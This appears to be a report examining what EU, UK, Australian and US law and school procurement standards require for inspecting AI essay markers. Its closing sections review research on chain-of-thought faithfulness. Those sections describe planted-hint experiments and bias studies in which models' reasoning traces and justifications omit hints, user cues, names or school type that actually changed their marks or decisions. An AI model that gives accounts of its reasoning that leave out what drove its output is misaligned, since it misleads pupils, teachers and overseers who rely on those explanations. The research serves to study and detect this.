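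Article 14 requires the company to design the marker so that a teacher can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. The article refers only to available "interpretation tools", so the company does not have to invent a way to explain a mark. The company must also help the teacher stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions.

Under Article 26, the district must appoint competent supervisors with the authority to intervene, and tell pupils that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. The logs must record events that help people spot risks and monitor the system. For the essay marker, that might mean the time, the model version, the input and the mark. The Act doesn't explicitly require the log to include the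 reasoning. Six months is also short for a school. If a January essay counted towards a summer grade, the district could lawfully delete the record before the pupil appealed in September, unless another law required it to keep the record longer.

Public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Article 27 requires them to describe who might suffer harm, how staff will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A good assessment could prompt a district to test for the kind of group disparity that the Dutch agency missed, but it would not explain why a particular essay got 11. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to the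 Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

Article 86 is the only one of the six that gives the pupil herself a right to an explanation. RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the wording, which lets her ask the district for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. If her 11 were a final mark, the district might tell her that the model proposed it, that a teacher confirmed it after reading the essay, and that she lost most marks for lack of evidence.

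That answer explains the district's decision, and it could satisfy Article 86 without explaining how the model arrived at 11. The district may struggle to give even that answer if the company supplied only a number. Because the pupil's claim is against the district, the district needs to get the information from the company before signing the contract.

### Whether Article 13 requires a reasoning trace

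Article 13 comes closest to a general rule on inspectability. It requires companies to design high-risk systems whose operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*. One could fairly argue from those words that schools should get the reasoning trace. A teacher who sees only a score of 11 doesn't know what the model gave credit for, and can hardly interpret the score. If the model has already written a trace, the company is withholding something that would help. The district also needs reasons to give a pupil who relies on Article 86.

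The rest of the article makes this reading hard to defend. It requires transparency of an "appropriate type and degree", judged by whether the company and the district can meet their other duties. Most of what follows concerns the instructions for use, which must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. That qualification would make little sense if every high-risk system had to show its reasoning. Article 13 also applies to exam monitors and random forests, which produce no reasoning trace, so it cannot impose a general duty to supply one.

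An engineering guide to the Act, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, gives the less demanding interpretation. It presents the instructions for use as the main requirement and explainability techniques as one way to help meet it.

The better reading is therefore that documentation and interpretable outputs suffice. A provider would still have to supply more than a mark of 11 and a sales brochure. Suppose its instructions state that 85% of the model's marks were within two marks of a teacher's, that a second run changes one mark in five, and that the model tends to undermark essays of fewer than 200 words. A teacher would then know not to rank a pupil with 12 above one with 11, and would look again at a short essay with a low mark. She would be interpreting the output properly without seeing any reasoning. She could not learn any of this from a reasoning trace for one essay.

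Some disagreement is likely to continue over what "sufficiently transparent" means, because the May draft covers only classification. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that guidelines on the duties themselves will come later. Until then, a supplier can set its own standard, and a school can dispute it.

The answer also affects the developer of the underlying language model. Article 25 requires that developer and the company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. If Article 13 required a trace, the company would have a strong basis for demanding one from the developer. On the less demanding reading, the developer can withhold the trace and supply test results and known limitations instead.

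### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending law took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI systems used in education. The postponement covers Articles 11, 13, 14, 26 and 27. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

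Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its starting date did not change. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives that date as 2 August 2026. The right may have no practical effect until December 2027, because it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until then. A pupil could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which has been law since 2024, but no court has settled the point.

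If a company puts a marking system on the market before 2 December 2027, the new rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The company can keep selling copies of the same model to new customers as long as the design stays the same. For systems intended for public authorities, both provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A private school that does not count as a public authority has no such deadline. It could buy an admissions ranker in November 2027 and use it indefinitely without the high-risk duties, provided that nobody changed the design significantly.

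Language models are less likely to benefit for long. Developers replace them often, and a company that builds on someone else's model may have to switch when the developer withdraws the old version. The Act does not specify whether a new underlying model is a significant change. For an essay marker, it seems as significant as any change could be, since the model produces the mark. By contrast, a random forest that predicts dropout could stay the same for years.

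The technical standards were supposed to turn the Act's general wording into instructions that a company could follow. A company that meets a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then, one standard, on quality management, had been published, and the others were still in development. A supplier therefore cannot yet point to a harmonised standard for transparency, and a district cannot write one into its contract.

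### What a pupil can already ask for under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018, regardless of the AI Act's high-risk list and postponed dates. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

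The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of December 2023 made it harder for a school to avoid the "solely" condition by having a teacher click "approve". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score to her, and the lender that made the decision would not understand it.

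The judgment matters for cheating accusations, where the AI Act leaves the largest gap. If a university in the EU gave a student zero because a detector gave their work a score of 100%, it would clearly be drawing strongly on the score. If it held a proper hearing and considered drafts, other evidence and the student's account, it probably would not be. SCHUFA kept its own records and sold scores from them, but the software company usually processes the data on the university's behalf, so the student would normally send the request to the university.

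A GDPR claim about the district's practice essays would be weakest on how seriously the pupil is affected. Missing a revision class is a disadvantage, but a court might not find it similar in significance to being refused a loan. A claim about a final grade that decides university entry would be much stronger.

The Court said more about the content of an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

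This is the nearest EU law comes to requiring faithfulness. In the earlier example, a pupil's predicted mark of 11 pulled her essay's mark down from 14 or 15 without this being disclosed. If the decision came under Article 22, the model's comment about missing evidence would be inadequate because it does not describe the procedure actually applied. An answer of the kind the Court suggested, such as "with a predicted mark of 14, your essay would have received 14", would have revealed the predicted mark's influence.

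The judgment also counts against just giving a pupil the reasoning trace, since the pupil could fairly complain that it was neither concise nor intelligible. Someone at the district would first have to check whether the trace was true, then turn it into a short explanation.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. The Court also ruled that national laws cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. In Houston, the judge thought the proper remedy would be to overturn the school district's policy and leave SAS's trade secrets intact. In the EU, by contrast, an independent authority can examine the secret material and decide what a pupil needs to know, though she still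 may not see the code herself.

People also have a general right of access to their personal data, which does not depend on Article 22. In Nowak (C-434/16), decided in 2017, the Court held that an exam candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. The same logic would cover a language model's comments on an essay, and arguably its reasoning trace, if the district or the company has kept it. An access request cannot force anyone to create or keep a trace, and countries may restrict access in some circumstances.

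The GDPR and Article 86 therefore cover partly different cases. The GDPR right is stronger on content but depends on the decision being automated, while Article 86 also covers decisions in which a teacher played a real part, provided that the system is high-risk. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give the person the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues in a commentary that its practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. This may be too pessimistic for schools, because most will keep a teacher involved in final grade decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR then tends not to cover.

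### Whether a country or a school can demand more

A stricter national law that allowed only AI systems with visible reasoning in schools would be legally risky under the AI Act. The Act is based on the EU's power to create common rules for the single market, and its first recital says that countries may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. The draft guidelines add that national powers over education do not change how the Act classifies school systems or what duties apply to them.

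Article 2(11) makes an explicit exception for employees by allowing national laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. A country could therefore give teachers rated by software, as Houston's were, a right to inspect it. The Act has no equivalent clause for pupils.

Countries can still do something for pupils, though how much probably depends on what the national rule regulates. A ban on selling AI essay markers without a visible reasoning trace would restrict the marketing of a product, and a supplier could challenge it. A rule that exam boards must give reasons for every mark, or that a person must always read the script, concerns how public bodies make decisions, which countries regulated long before those bodies used AI. France's requirement that universities publish their admissions criteria is one such rule. The Act also leaves room for national law to place other duties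 on deployers. But a strict enough rule about decisions could keep products off the market as effectively as a ban, and the Court of Justice has not yet decided how strict such a rule can be.

A school district has more freedom, because it can decline to buy a product without banning it. EU procurement law lets public buyers ask for more than the legal minimum if their conditions relate to what they are buying, are proportionate and do not unjustifiably favour particular suppliers. Requiring a full reasoning trace could break these rules if only one supplier could provide it and a shorter explanation would serve the same purpose.

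The district would have a stronger case if it specified what its staff must be able to do, such as finding the passages that lost marks or rerunning an essay without the pupil's predicted grade. Procurement law expressly allows such functional requirements. A ministry that ordered every state school to require a trace would have a weaker case than a single district, because its order would exclude suppliers who could not comply from most of the national market.

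## Checking what school buyers and authorities outside the EU already require

School districts outside the EU can't rely on the AI Act, but they can set conditions when they buy. In the US, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the union that backed the Houston teachers, has negotiated contract terms for AI products in schools, and Microsoft and Anthropic have signed up to them. One of the ten principles in the terms is titled "Human Oversight and Explainability", which makes them look like an inspectability rule that a US district could adopt today.

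### How the union's terms get into a contract

The *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is an agreement that each participating AI company signs with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre for teachers in New York. The AFT set up the academy in 2025 through a five-year, $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). The two companies that have signed are therefore partners of the organisation that is supposed to police them.

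Microsoft signed the agreement on 7 September 2026. A school district is not a party to it, so Microsoft's signature alone doesn't protect the district, which first has to ask for the protections. Microsoft must offer them within 90 days of signing, and the two sides then write them into the district's existing licence or privacy agreement, or into an addendum. The wording can differ from the standard as long as the protections are at least as strong. Once they are in the contract, the district can end it over a serious breach that the company fails to fix, and can seek damages.

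Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the protections would take effect for every district on 1 November, whether or not the district did anything, according to Gioino (2026) in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*. But in its fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, Microsoft promises only to make them "available" from that date, and the agreement itself covers customers who have "opted in". A district would be wise to go by the agreement and get the terms in writing. Few seem to have done so yet, since about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest by 2 December, according to Keierleber in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*.

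The academy can enforce the standard too, but slowly. Before it can remove a company from the scheme, it must consult the company, give it reasonable time to fix the problem and take any disagreement to senior staff. A company can also leave with 60 days' notice. Removal does not cancel terms that a district has put in its own contract, which is another reason for a district not to rely on the academy.

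### What Principle 4 asks for

Under Principle 4, a company must publish a plain-language document that explains how its educational products generate outputs, summarises the training data, and lists known limitations and the ways the products fail. It must also publish a model card or similar document on what the products can do and how people can oversee them. It must tell users when they are dealing with AI, test for fairness across different groups of pupils, and let districts switch products off by age or grade. If the company fails to supply a required transparency document, it is in material breach and the academy may pause the product's use.

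All of this is product documentation, from which the pupil with 11 out of 20 would learn nothing about her own essay. A marking company would comply if it returned only a number, even if it had a full reasoning trace that it did not share.

The principle's rule on human review does not clearly require a model to show its reasoning. The rule says no AI system may make decisions "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval", and a review is arguably not meaningful if the teacher has no idea what the model based its mark on. But a teacher can review an essay mark properly by reading the essay, without any explanation from the model. The argument for reading a reasoning-trace requirement into Article 13 of the AI Act has a similar weakness.

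The review rule is also looser than the publicity suggests, because "allowing for" a review doesn't mean carrying one out. The district could probably release all 10,000 marks unread and tell pupils that they may ask a teacher to look again. In its announcement, AFT promised that AI "cannot make decisions without human oversight", which sounds like a person checking each one. In its fact sheet, Microsoft promises human review of "high-risk decisions", a limit that does not appear in Principle 4. A district that wants a teacher to confirm every mark before release should state that requirement explicitly.

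The duty to tell users about AI also has a gap, because it covers only people who interact with the product. If a teacher uploads pupils' essays, only the teacher sees the notice, so the pupils may never learn that a model marked their work.

### What the privacy terms do to the evidence

Most of the standard is about data, and some of its data terms affect inspection more than Principle 4 does. Principle 3 gives the district and its pupils ownership of every prompt, response, file and AI-generated output, and lets the district export them. The district can therefore get any comments the marking system stores on essays. The district could argue that a stored reasoning trace is also an output, but the standard doesn't mention traces and a company might disagree.

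But the standard also encourages deletion. For the products it uses, the academy plans to erase prompts and outputs at the end of each session, unless it has chosen to keep them longer for a specific educational purpose. With a "zero data retention" service, the company stores nothing, and the customer is solely responsible for keeping records. The standard requires audit logs to be kept for at least 180 days, but these record who looked at pupils' data, so they would not show how the model reached a mark.

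Deleting quickly is sensible for privacy but bad for appeals, since the evidence could be gone before a pupil complains. The district could avoid this by copying each mark and comment, with the name of the model version, into its own records before the company deletes its copy. If it also wants traces, it has to decide that before the first essay is submitted.

Principle 1 forbids companies to use pupils' data to train or "benchmark" any AI model, with a narrow exception for safety. The marking company therefore could not use the district's essays to measure the model's accuracy for its own purposes. The ban applies only to the company, so the district could still have teachers re-mark a sample and compare the results, but it would need to plan and pay for that itself.

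### What falls outside the standard

The standard covers generative AI products "primarily designed and marketed" for education. It expressly excludes general-purpose software for office work, communication, search, cloud computing and development, even if schools use it. The standard therefore doesn't protect a teacher who marks essays with an ordinary office assistant, though it might if the teacher used an education product from the same company.

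The invented district's marking service is an educational product, but the company that sells it has signed nothing. If that company rents a model through a large developer's general cloud service, the developer's signature doesn't help either, because the standard excludes that service. The district would have to persuade the marking company itself to accept the terms.

The word "generative" excludes even more. Dropout predictors, most exam monitors and the scoring system behind Houston's dismissals generate no text. The standard would not have covered any of the seven disputes described earlier, so it misses the systems where an explanation would be most useful.

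Under Principle 4, the academy also "will instruct" educators that they cannot use AI in certain ways, "no exceptions", including automated grading without human review, automated disciplinary decisions and automated placement in courses or ability groups. This list looks stricter than anything else in the document, but it does not require the company to block these uses, and another clause makes clear that the standard places no obligations on districts. A district that graded every essay automatically might be ignoring its teachers' training, but it would not be breaking this part of the standard.

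Families can enforce even less. Principle 7 requires each company to produce plain-language guides and answers to common questions. These are for information only, and neither districts nor parents can sue over them. Microsoft published its guide for parents on 2 December, a few days before the 90-day deadline.

### What Anthropic signed

The AFT and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers, announced Anthropic's agreement on 10 November. The AFT said the agreement makes the standards enforceable in "thousands of U.S. K-12 schools" (kindergarten to the end of secondary school). Anthropic's copy of the National Academy for AI Instruction standard has the same two-year term, preamble and definitions as Microsoft's, including the exclusion of general-purpose products, but is two pages shorter. Microsoft's copy contains several notes specific to the company. One exempts two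 public-speaking coaches from the limits on data collection, and another sets a target of December 2027 for an AI-management certificate that Microsoft does not yet have.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which is based on information from the AFT, reports that the standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, also reports that the terms will apply to existing agreements. But Anthropic's copy of the standard, like Microsoft's, makes the protections available "upon request". Automatic coverage would be better for districts because they wouldn't need to know about the standard to benefit from it. A district that uses Claude for Teachers could settle the matter by asking Anthropic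 to confirm in writing that the protections apply automatically.

The products also differ. Claude for Teachers is for educators only, in line with Anthropic's minimum age of 18 for Claude, so pupils see its output only through a teacher. Sparks reports that Anthropic warned in August that uploading pupils' work without the district's approval could break federal privacy law.

Anthropic already had contract terms for public schools before it signed. Its *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), in effect since 28 August, covers confidentiality, termination, disputes, accessibility and changes to the terms, but contains nothing about explaining an output. Compared with those terms, even a duty to publish a general explanation is progress.

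OpenAI, the academy's other corporate partner, was still negotiating in September. Keierleber's December report names only Anthropic as having joined Microsoft. Google, which Keierleber calls the leading supplier of education technology to US schools, is in a dispute with New York, Los Angeles and other districts over AI features in its software.

### Objections to the standard

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who has campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger". She complained that it does little about AI's effects on pupils' learning and well-being. Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, replied that the terms give the company a chance to "raise the bar" and address some of the concerns. He also argued that companies have a special responsibility to commit to safety and privacy until lawmakers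 act.

Clancy is right that the contract terms can't show whether a tool helps anyone learn. They do address well-being, by banning companion-style chatbots and features designed to keep pupils engaged for longer than a task requires. But a parent who thinks young children should not use AI at all will have little interest in a better contract.

Sparks raises a more technical doubt about "de-identified" data on how people use the products. Companies may use this data to improve the products, though not to train generative models. Studies have found that AI can often identify the people behind supposedly anonymous data by combining scattered details. No study has tested this on pupils' data, so the size of the risk in schools is unknown.

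Other campaigners were more supportive. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, applauded the unions, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, wants the standard written into law.

Hardly anyone in this debate has asked for the reasons behind individual decisions. Parents and unions are mainly worried about data, screen time and chatbots that imitate friends. The standard reflects those priorities, so a buyer who wants inspectable reasoning has to add that requirement.

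### England's product standards and exam rules

England has separate rules for AI products and for exams. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated on 19 January 2026, sets out product safety standards for tools used in schools and colleges. The headings include filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, testing, governance, cognitive development, mental health and manipulation. None of them is about explaining an output. The governance standard asks suppliers to have a complaints procedure, but for safety problems rather than disputed marks.

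The standards are guidance, so a school does not automatically break the law by buying a product without checking it against them. However, the national safeguarding guidance, which schools must take into account, refers to the standards. The standards also cover only generative AI, so an English school buying a dropout predictor would get no more help from them than a US school gets from the AFT.

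Ofqual's rules have more force, because an exam board that breaks them can face regulatory action. Ofqual last updated its policy on AI on 16 July 2026, but the ban on AI as a sole marker comes from an older definition, quoted by Gateway Qualifications, of an assessor as "a person" who makes judgements about a learner's attainment. Under that definition, an AI system could not be the sole marker however well it explained its marks. An exam board could still use a completely opaque model to look for human markers who seem too harsh, as long as people decided the marks.

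Ofqual calls this a precautionary approach. It counts a program that applies marking rules fixed by human experts, and cannot go beyond them, as an ordinary technical system rather than AI. A hand-written points table would therefore probably be exempt, as under the AI Act.

None of this would stop an English school from using the district's marking service for practice exams, because Ofqual regulates qualifications and practice exams aren't qualifications. The product safety standards would still be relevant, and UK data-protection law would still apply.

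Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, has gone further in public than the rules do. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that he told MPs students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He also warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. Students can currently ask for a second human review. If a model gave the first mark, the reviewer would have to either work out what the model had given marks for or ignore its mark and start again. Starting again is easier, but it wouldn't show whether the model had made the same mistake in other scripts.

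The exam industry would like to move faster. The e-Assessment Association, a trade body, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that AI's place in assessment is no longer in question and that the task now is to build the evidence and governance to use it at scale. If Ofqual ever let AI mark alone, it would need another protection to replace the human marker, and Bauckham's comment suggests that reasons for each mark could be one.

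### Australia's framework

Australia's education ministers published a national framework for generative AI in schools in 2023 and have since reviewed it. It is guidance for schools, education departments and suppliers, organised around six principles. Under the transparency principle, suppliers should make sure users broadly understand a tool's methods and possible biases. This again calls for product documentation, and a broad understanding is a low standard.

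The framework is more ambitious on contestability. People affected by a generative AI tool should be able to question its outputs and any decisions based on them, and teachers and school leaders remain responsible for those decisions. If the pupil who got 11 were Australian, she could cite this principle and ask her school to justify the mark. The school could answer with a teacher's reasons for the mark, without needing to know how the model produced it.

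Such guidance matters more where the government is also the buyer. Australian states run most public schools, and some education departments have built their own chatbots, such as NSWEduChat in New South Wales. These departments can decide what their chatbots show teachers without negotiating with a school software company, although they may still depend on another developer's model.

### US law on automated decisions

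Colorado came closest to giving people a right to know the reasons for a decision. Its 2024 act on high-risk AI covered "consequential decisions", including those about education enrolment and educational opportunities. If such a decision went against someone, the organisation using the AI had to state the principal reasons, including how and how much the AI had contributed. It also had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. This would have been far more useful to a rejected applicant than a model card.

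Lawmakers postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026. They then appear to have replaced the act in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which is due to start in January 2027 and keeps some right to an explanation and human review. A Colorado school should check the current text before relying on either version. The 2024 act also applied to those "doing business" in the state, and it is doubtful whether that phrase includes a public school district.

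California's privacy regulations have a similar limit. From January 2027, people can ask a business about the logic of an automated system that made a significant decision about them and how the business used the result. Significant decisions include admissions, qualifications, suspensions and expulsions. But the rules cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human judgement. The underlying privacy law covers for-profit businesses, so a state school that rejected applicants by algorithm would not have to answer such a request, though a commercial college would.

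For most US pupils, the more useful law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which lets parents, and students once they turn 18, see education records within 45 days of asking. These records would normally include a mark and comment that the district stores, or that a company stores on its behalf, and would probably include a stored reasoning trace about one pupil's essay. But FERPA doesn't require anyone to create a record, or to keep one that nobody has asked to see. Families can request a correction and a hearing if a record is wrong, though courts have generally treated this as a way to fix a wrongly recorded grade, not to argue that the work deserved a better one.

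Washington, D.C., may add purchasing rules. The city council held a hearing on technology in schools on 9 October 2026, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted testimony urging it to adopt strong procurement guidelines for AI and automated decision-making systems. EPIC also proposed a framework for assessing risk. EPIC is an advocacy group, so its recommendations are not binding. Their scope is promising, though, because covering automated decision-making as well as AI could bring in the dropout scores and cheating flags that the AFT's standard leaves out.

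### How the instruments compare

None of these instruments requires a school to obtain a reasoning trace. Colorado's 2024 act has the strongest requirement to give reasons for individual decisions, but it may never have applied to public schools.

| Instrument | Legal force | Uses covered | Inspectability demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFT standard | Binding in a district's contract once included | Generative AI products designed for education | Product documentation |
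| Department for Education standards, England | Guidance | Generative AI products in schools and colleges | None for individual outputs |
| Ofqual's rules, England | Binding on exam boards | Marking for regulated qualifications | None, but a person must judge the work |
| Australian framework | Guidance | Generative AI in schools | Product documentation, plus a chance to question outputs |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Postponed, then apparently replaced | Consequential decisions, including education | Stated reasons for adverse decisions |
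| California's privacy regulations | Binding on businesses from January 2027 | Significant decisions with little human involvement | An account of the system's logic and how the business used the result |
| FERPA, US | Binding on schools that receive federal education funds | Education records | Access to whatever records exist |
| EPIC's proposals, Washington, D.C. | None | AI and automated decisions in schools | Not settled |

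## Testing whether the reasoning shown is the reasoning used

A district that wants a reasoning trace for every mark has to ask for one, since no existing rule requires it. Before paying for traces, the district should find out whether they show the reasoning the model used. A trace that omits what drove a mark could be worse than no trace, because it might reassure a teacher who would otherwise have checked the essay.

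### How a trace can matter and still leave things out

The mark a language model gives depends partly on what it has already written, so its reasoning trace can affect the mark. If the model marking our pupil's essay writes "the second argument lacks evidence", that sentence can lower the mark.

But the model also works from the essay, the mark scheme and, in the earlier example, the pupil's predicted mark. These can affect the mark without appearing in the trace, and they can affect the trace itself. A low predicted mark might make the model more likely to write a sentence about missing evidence, and that sentence might then lower the mark. In that case the trace influenced the mark, but it doesn't show why the model criticised the evidence.

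Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether a model's reasoning trace contributed to its answer by replacing the trace with three dots and having the model answer again. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. They ran this test on traces that didn't mention a hint in the question, even though the hint had changed the model's answer. In many of their settings, over 20% of these traces contributed to the answer, and in one setting 60% did. They conclude that a trace may be incomplete rather than false when it omits an influence, because a few paragraphs of text can't record everything in a computation spread across a network.

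That is a fair point about models, but it won't comfort the pupil. If her predicted mark lowered her score by three marks, a trace that is wrong about that misleads her about what she needs to know, even if it is accurate about everything else.

The district could ask the company to run the three-dots test on a few hundred essays. If the marks barely changed, the model didn't need its trace to produce them, and nobody should treat the trace as the explanation of a mark.

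### The planted-hint experiment

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from a type of experiment that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large recent version with multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question with no hint. Suppose it chooses B.
2. The model gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in chemistry believes the answer is D."
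3. The researcher keeps only the cases where the model switches to D, since the hint seems to have worked there.
4. A second AI system reads the traces from those cases and counts how many acknowledge the hint.

The best-known figures are from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The reasoning traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a trace's length does not show that it is complete.

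Young tested 12 models that their developers have released for anyone to run. On average, their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Traces acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when the model was told it had given that answer in an earlier conversation. A previous mark in a pupil's file is arguably more like the second hint than the first.

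These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Anthropic's figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Two ways of judging the same traces gave averages of 69.7% and 82.6%, and for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, they gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A regulator who required traces to be "at least 80% faithful" would therefore also have to specify the hints and the method of judging, or a supplier could choose a combination that its model passed.

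Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so a model that switched to the hinted answer by chance would count as influenced. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly, because it is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the hint by luck. Chance is a much bigger factor with essay marks, which can change from one run to the next.

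Young also compared the trace with the answer that a user sees. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it was 93% of traces and none of the answers. If essay markers behave similarly, the short comment that comes with a mark is a much poorer guide to hidden influences than the trace behind it. (How many suppliers will release that trace is a separate problem.)

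### Results from 2026 models

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in August, including several released this year. They asked questions of opinion, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle refugees, and gave the model a clue to the user's views. Some clues stated the user's leaning outright, while others were emails or browsing history from which the model could infer it. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, such as the results of a search of the user's files. The researchers counted only cases where the model took no firm position on the same question without a clue.

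They then checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. In all 15 models, the trace recorded this less often when the clue was only implied or when it came through a tool. The gap between clues in messages and clues from tools ranged from 8 percentage points in one model to 77 in another. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

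This is bad news for schools, because marking systems are more likely to receive the kinds of clue that traces in this study were least likely to mention. A letterhead, a file name or a record from the school's database may show that a pupil goes to a private school, but few systems will receive a sentence saying so.

Gema and colleagues also report a more useful figure than the share of traces that mention a clue. They multiply how often the answer follows the clue by how often the trace then fails to record it. Suppose, for illustration, that marker A changes 40% of marks when it is given the pupil's school type and mentions this in 90% of those cases, while marker B changes 3% of marks and never mentions it. A makes unreported changes to 4% of marks (40% × 10%) and B to 3%. Any sensible district would therefore buy B, even though it has the worst possible score for faithfulness.

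### What moves an essay mark

Quizzes and opinion questions differ considerably from marking. There is less research on essays, and it usually tests either the marks or the comments, but rarely whether the two match.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote 20 good essay answers in three versions: one in informal English, one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, and one with grammar mistakes. They told two models to judge only the content and not to penalise style. Both models still marked the informal versions down, by 1.9 and 1.2 points out of 10, and the non-native versions by 1.35 and 0.9. A comment attributing the lower mark to the argument would look proper from a model told to ignore style, but the study did not check whether the models' justifications did this.

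*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that written comments on the same essays changed with the description of the pupil. Pupils labelled as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female or learning-disabled, among others, got more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. A pupil reading only her own comment couldn't detect this, because each comment might be reasonable on its own.

The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same piece of writing different marks depending on the imaginary pupil's race, family income and type of school. The district's test below also uses school type as its cue. ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, but a buyer could repeat the experiment on a current model in an afternoon.

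Removing such labels only partly helps. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) found that GPT-4o could often infer a pupil's first language from the essay alone. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

The clearest evidence that a model's stated reasons can differ from what influenced its result comes from a task similar to marking, in which AI "judges" compare two answers and pick the better one. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), they favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over answers labelled 1950, and none of their justifications mentioned the date. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that justifications still rarely mentioned such labels, although the rate varied with the subject.

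Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide on 1,500 invented university applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the name, and checked whether the decision changed. Four of the models were 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to admit applicants whose names did not sound white, but this rarely appeared as a reason in their traces. In a loan example from the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the researchers changed one sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same level of debt as a fatal problem in one version and an acceptable risk in the other, and mentioned religion in neither, so someone who read only one of the traces would have no reason to doubt it.

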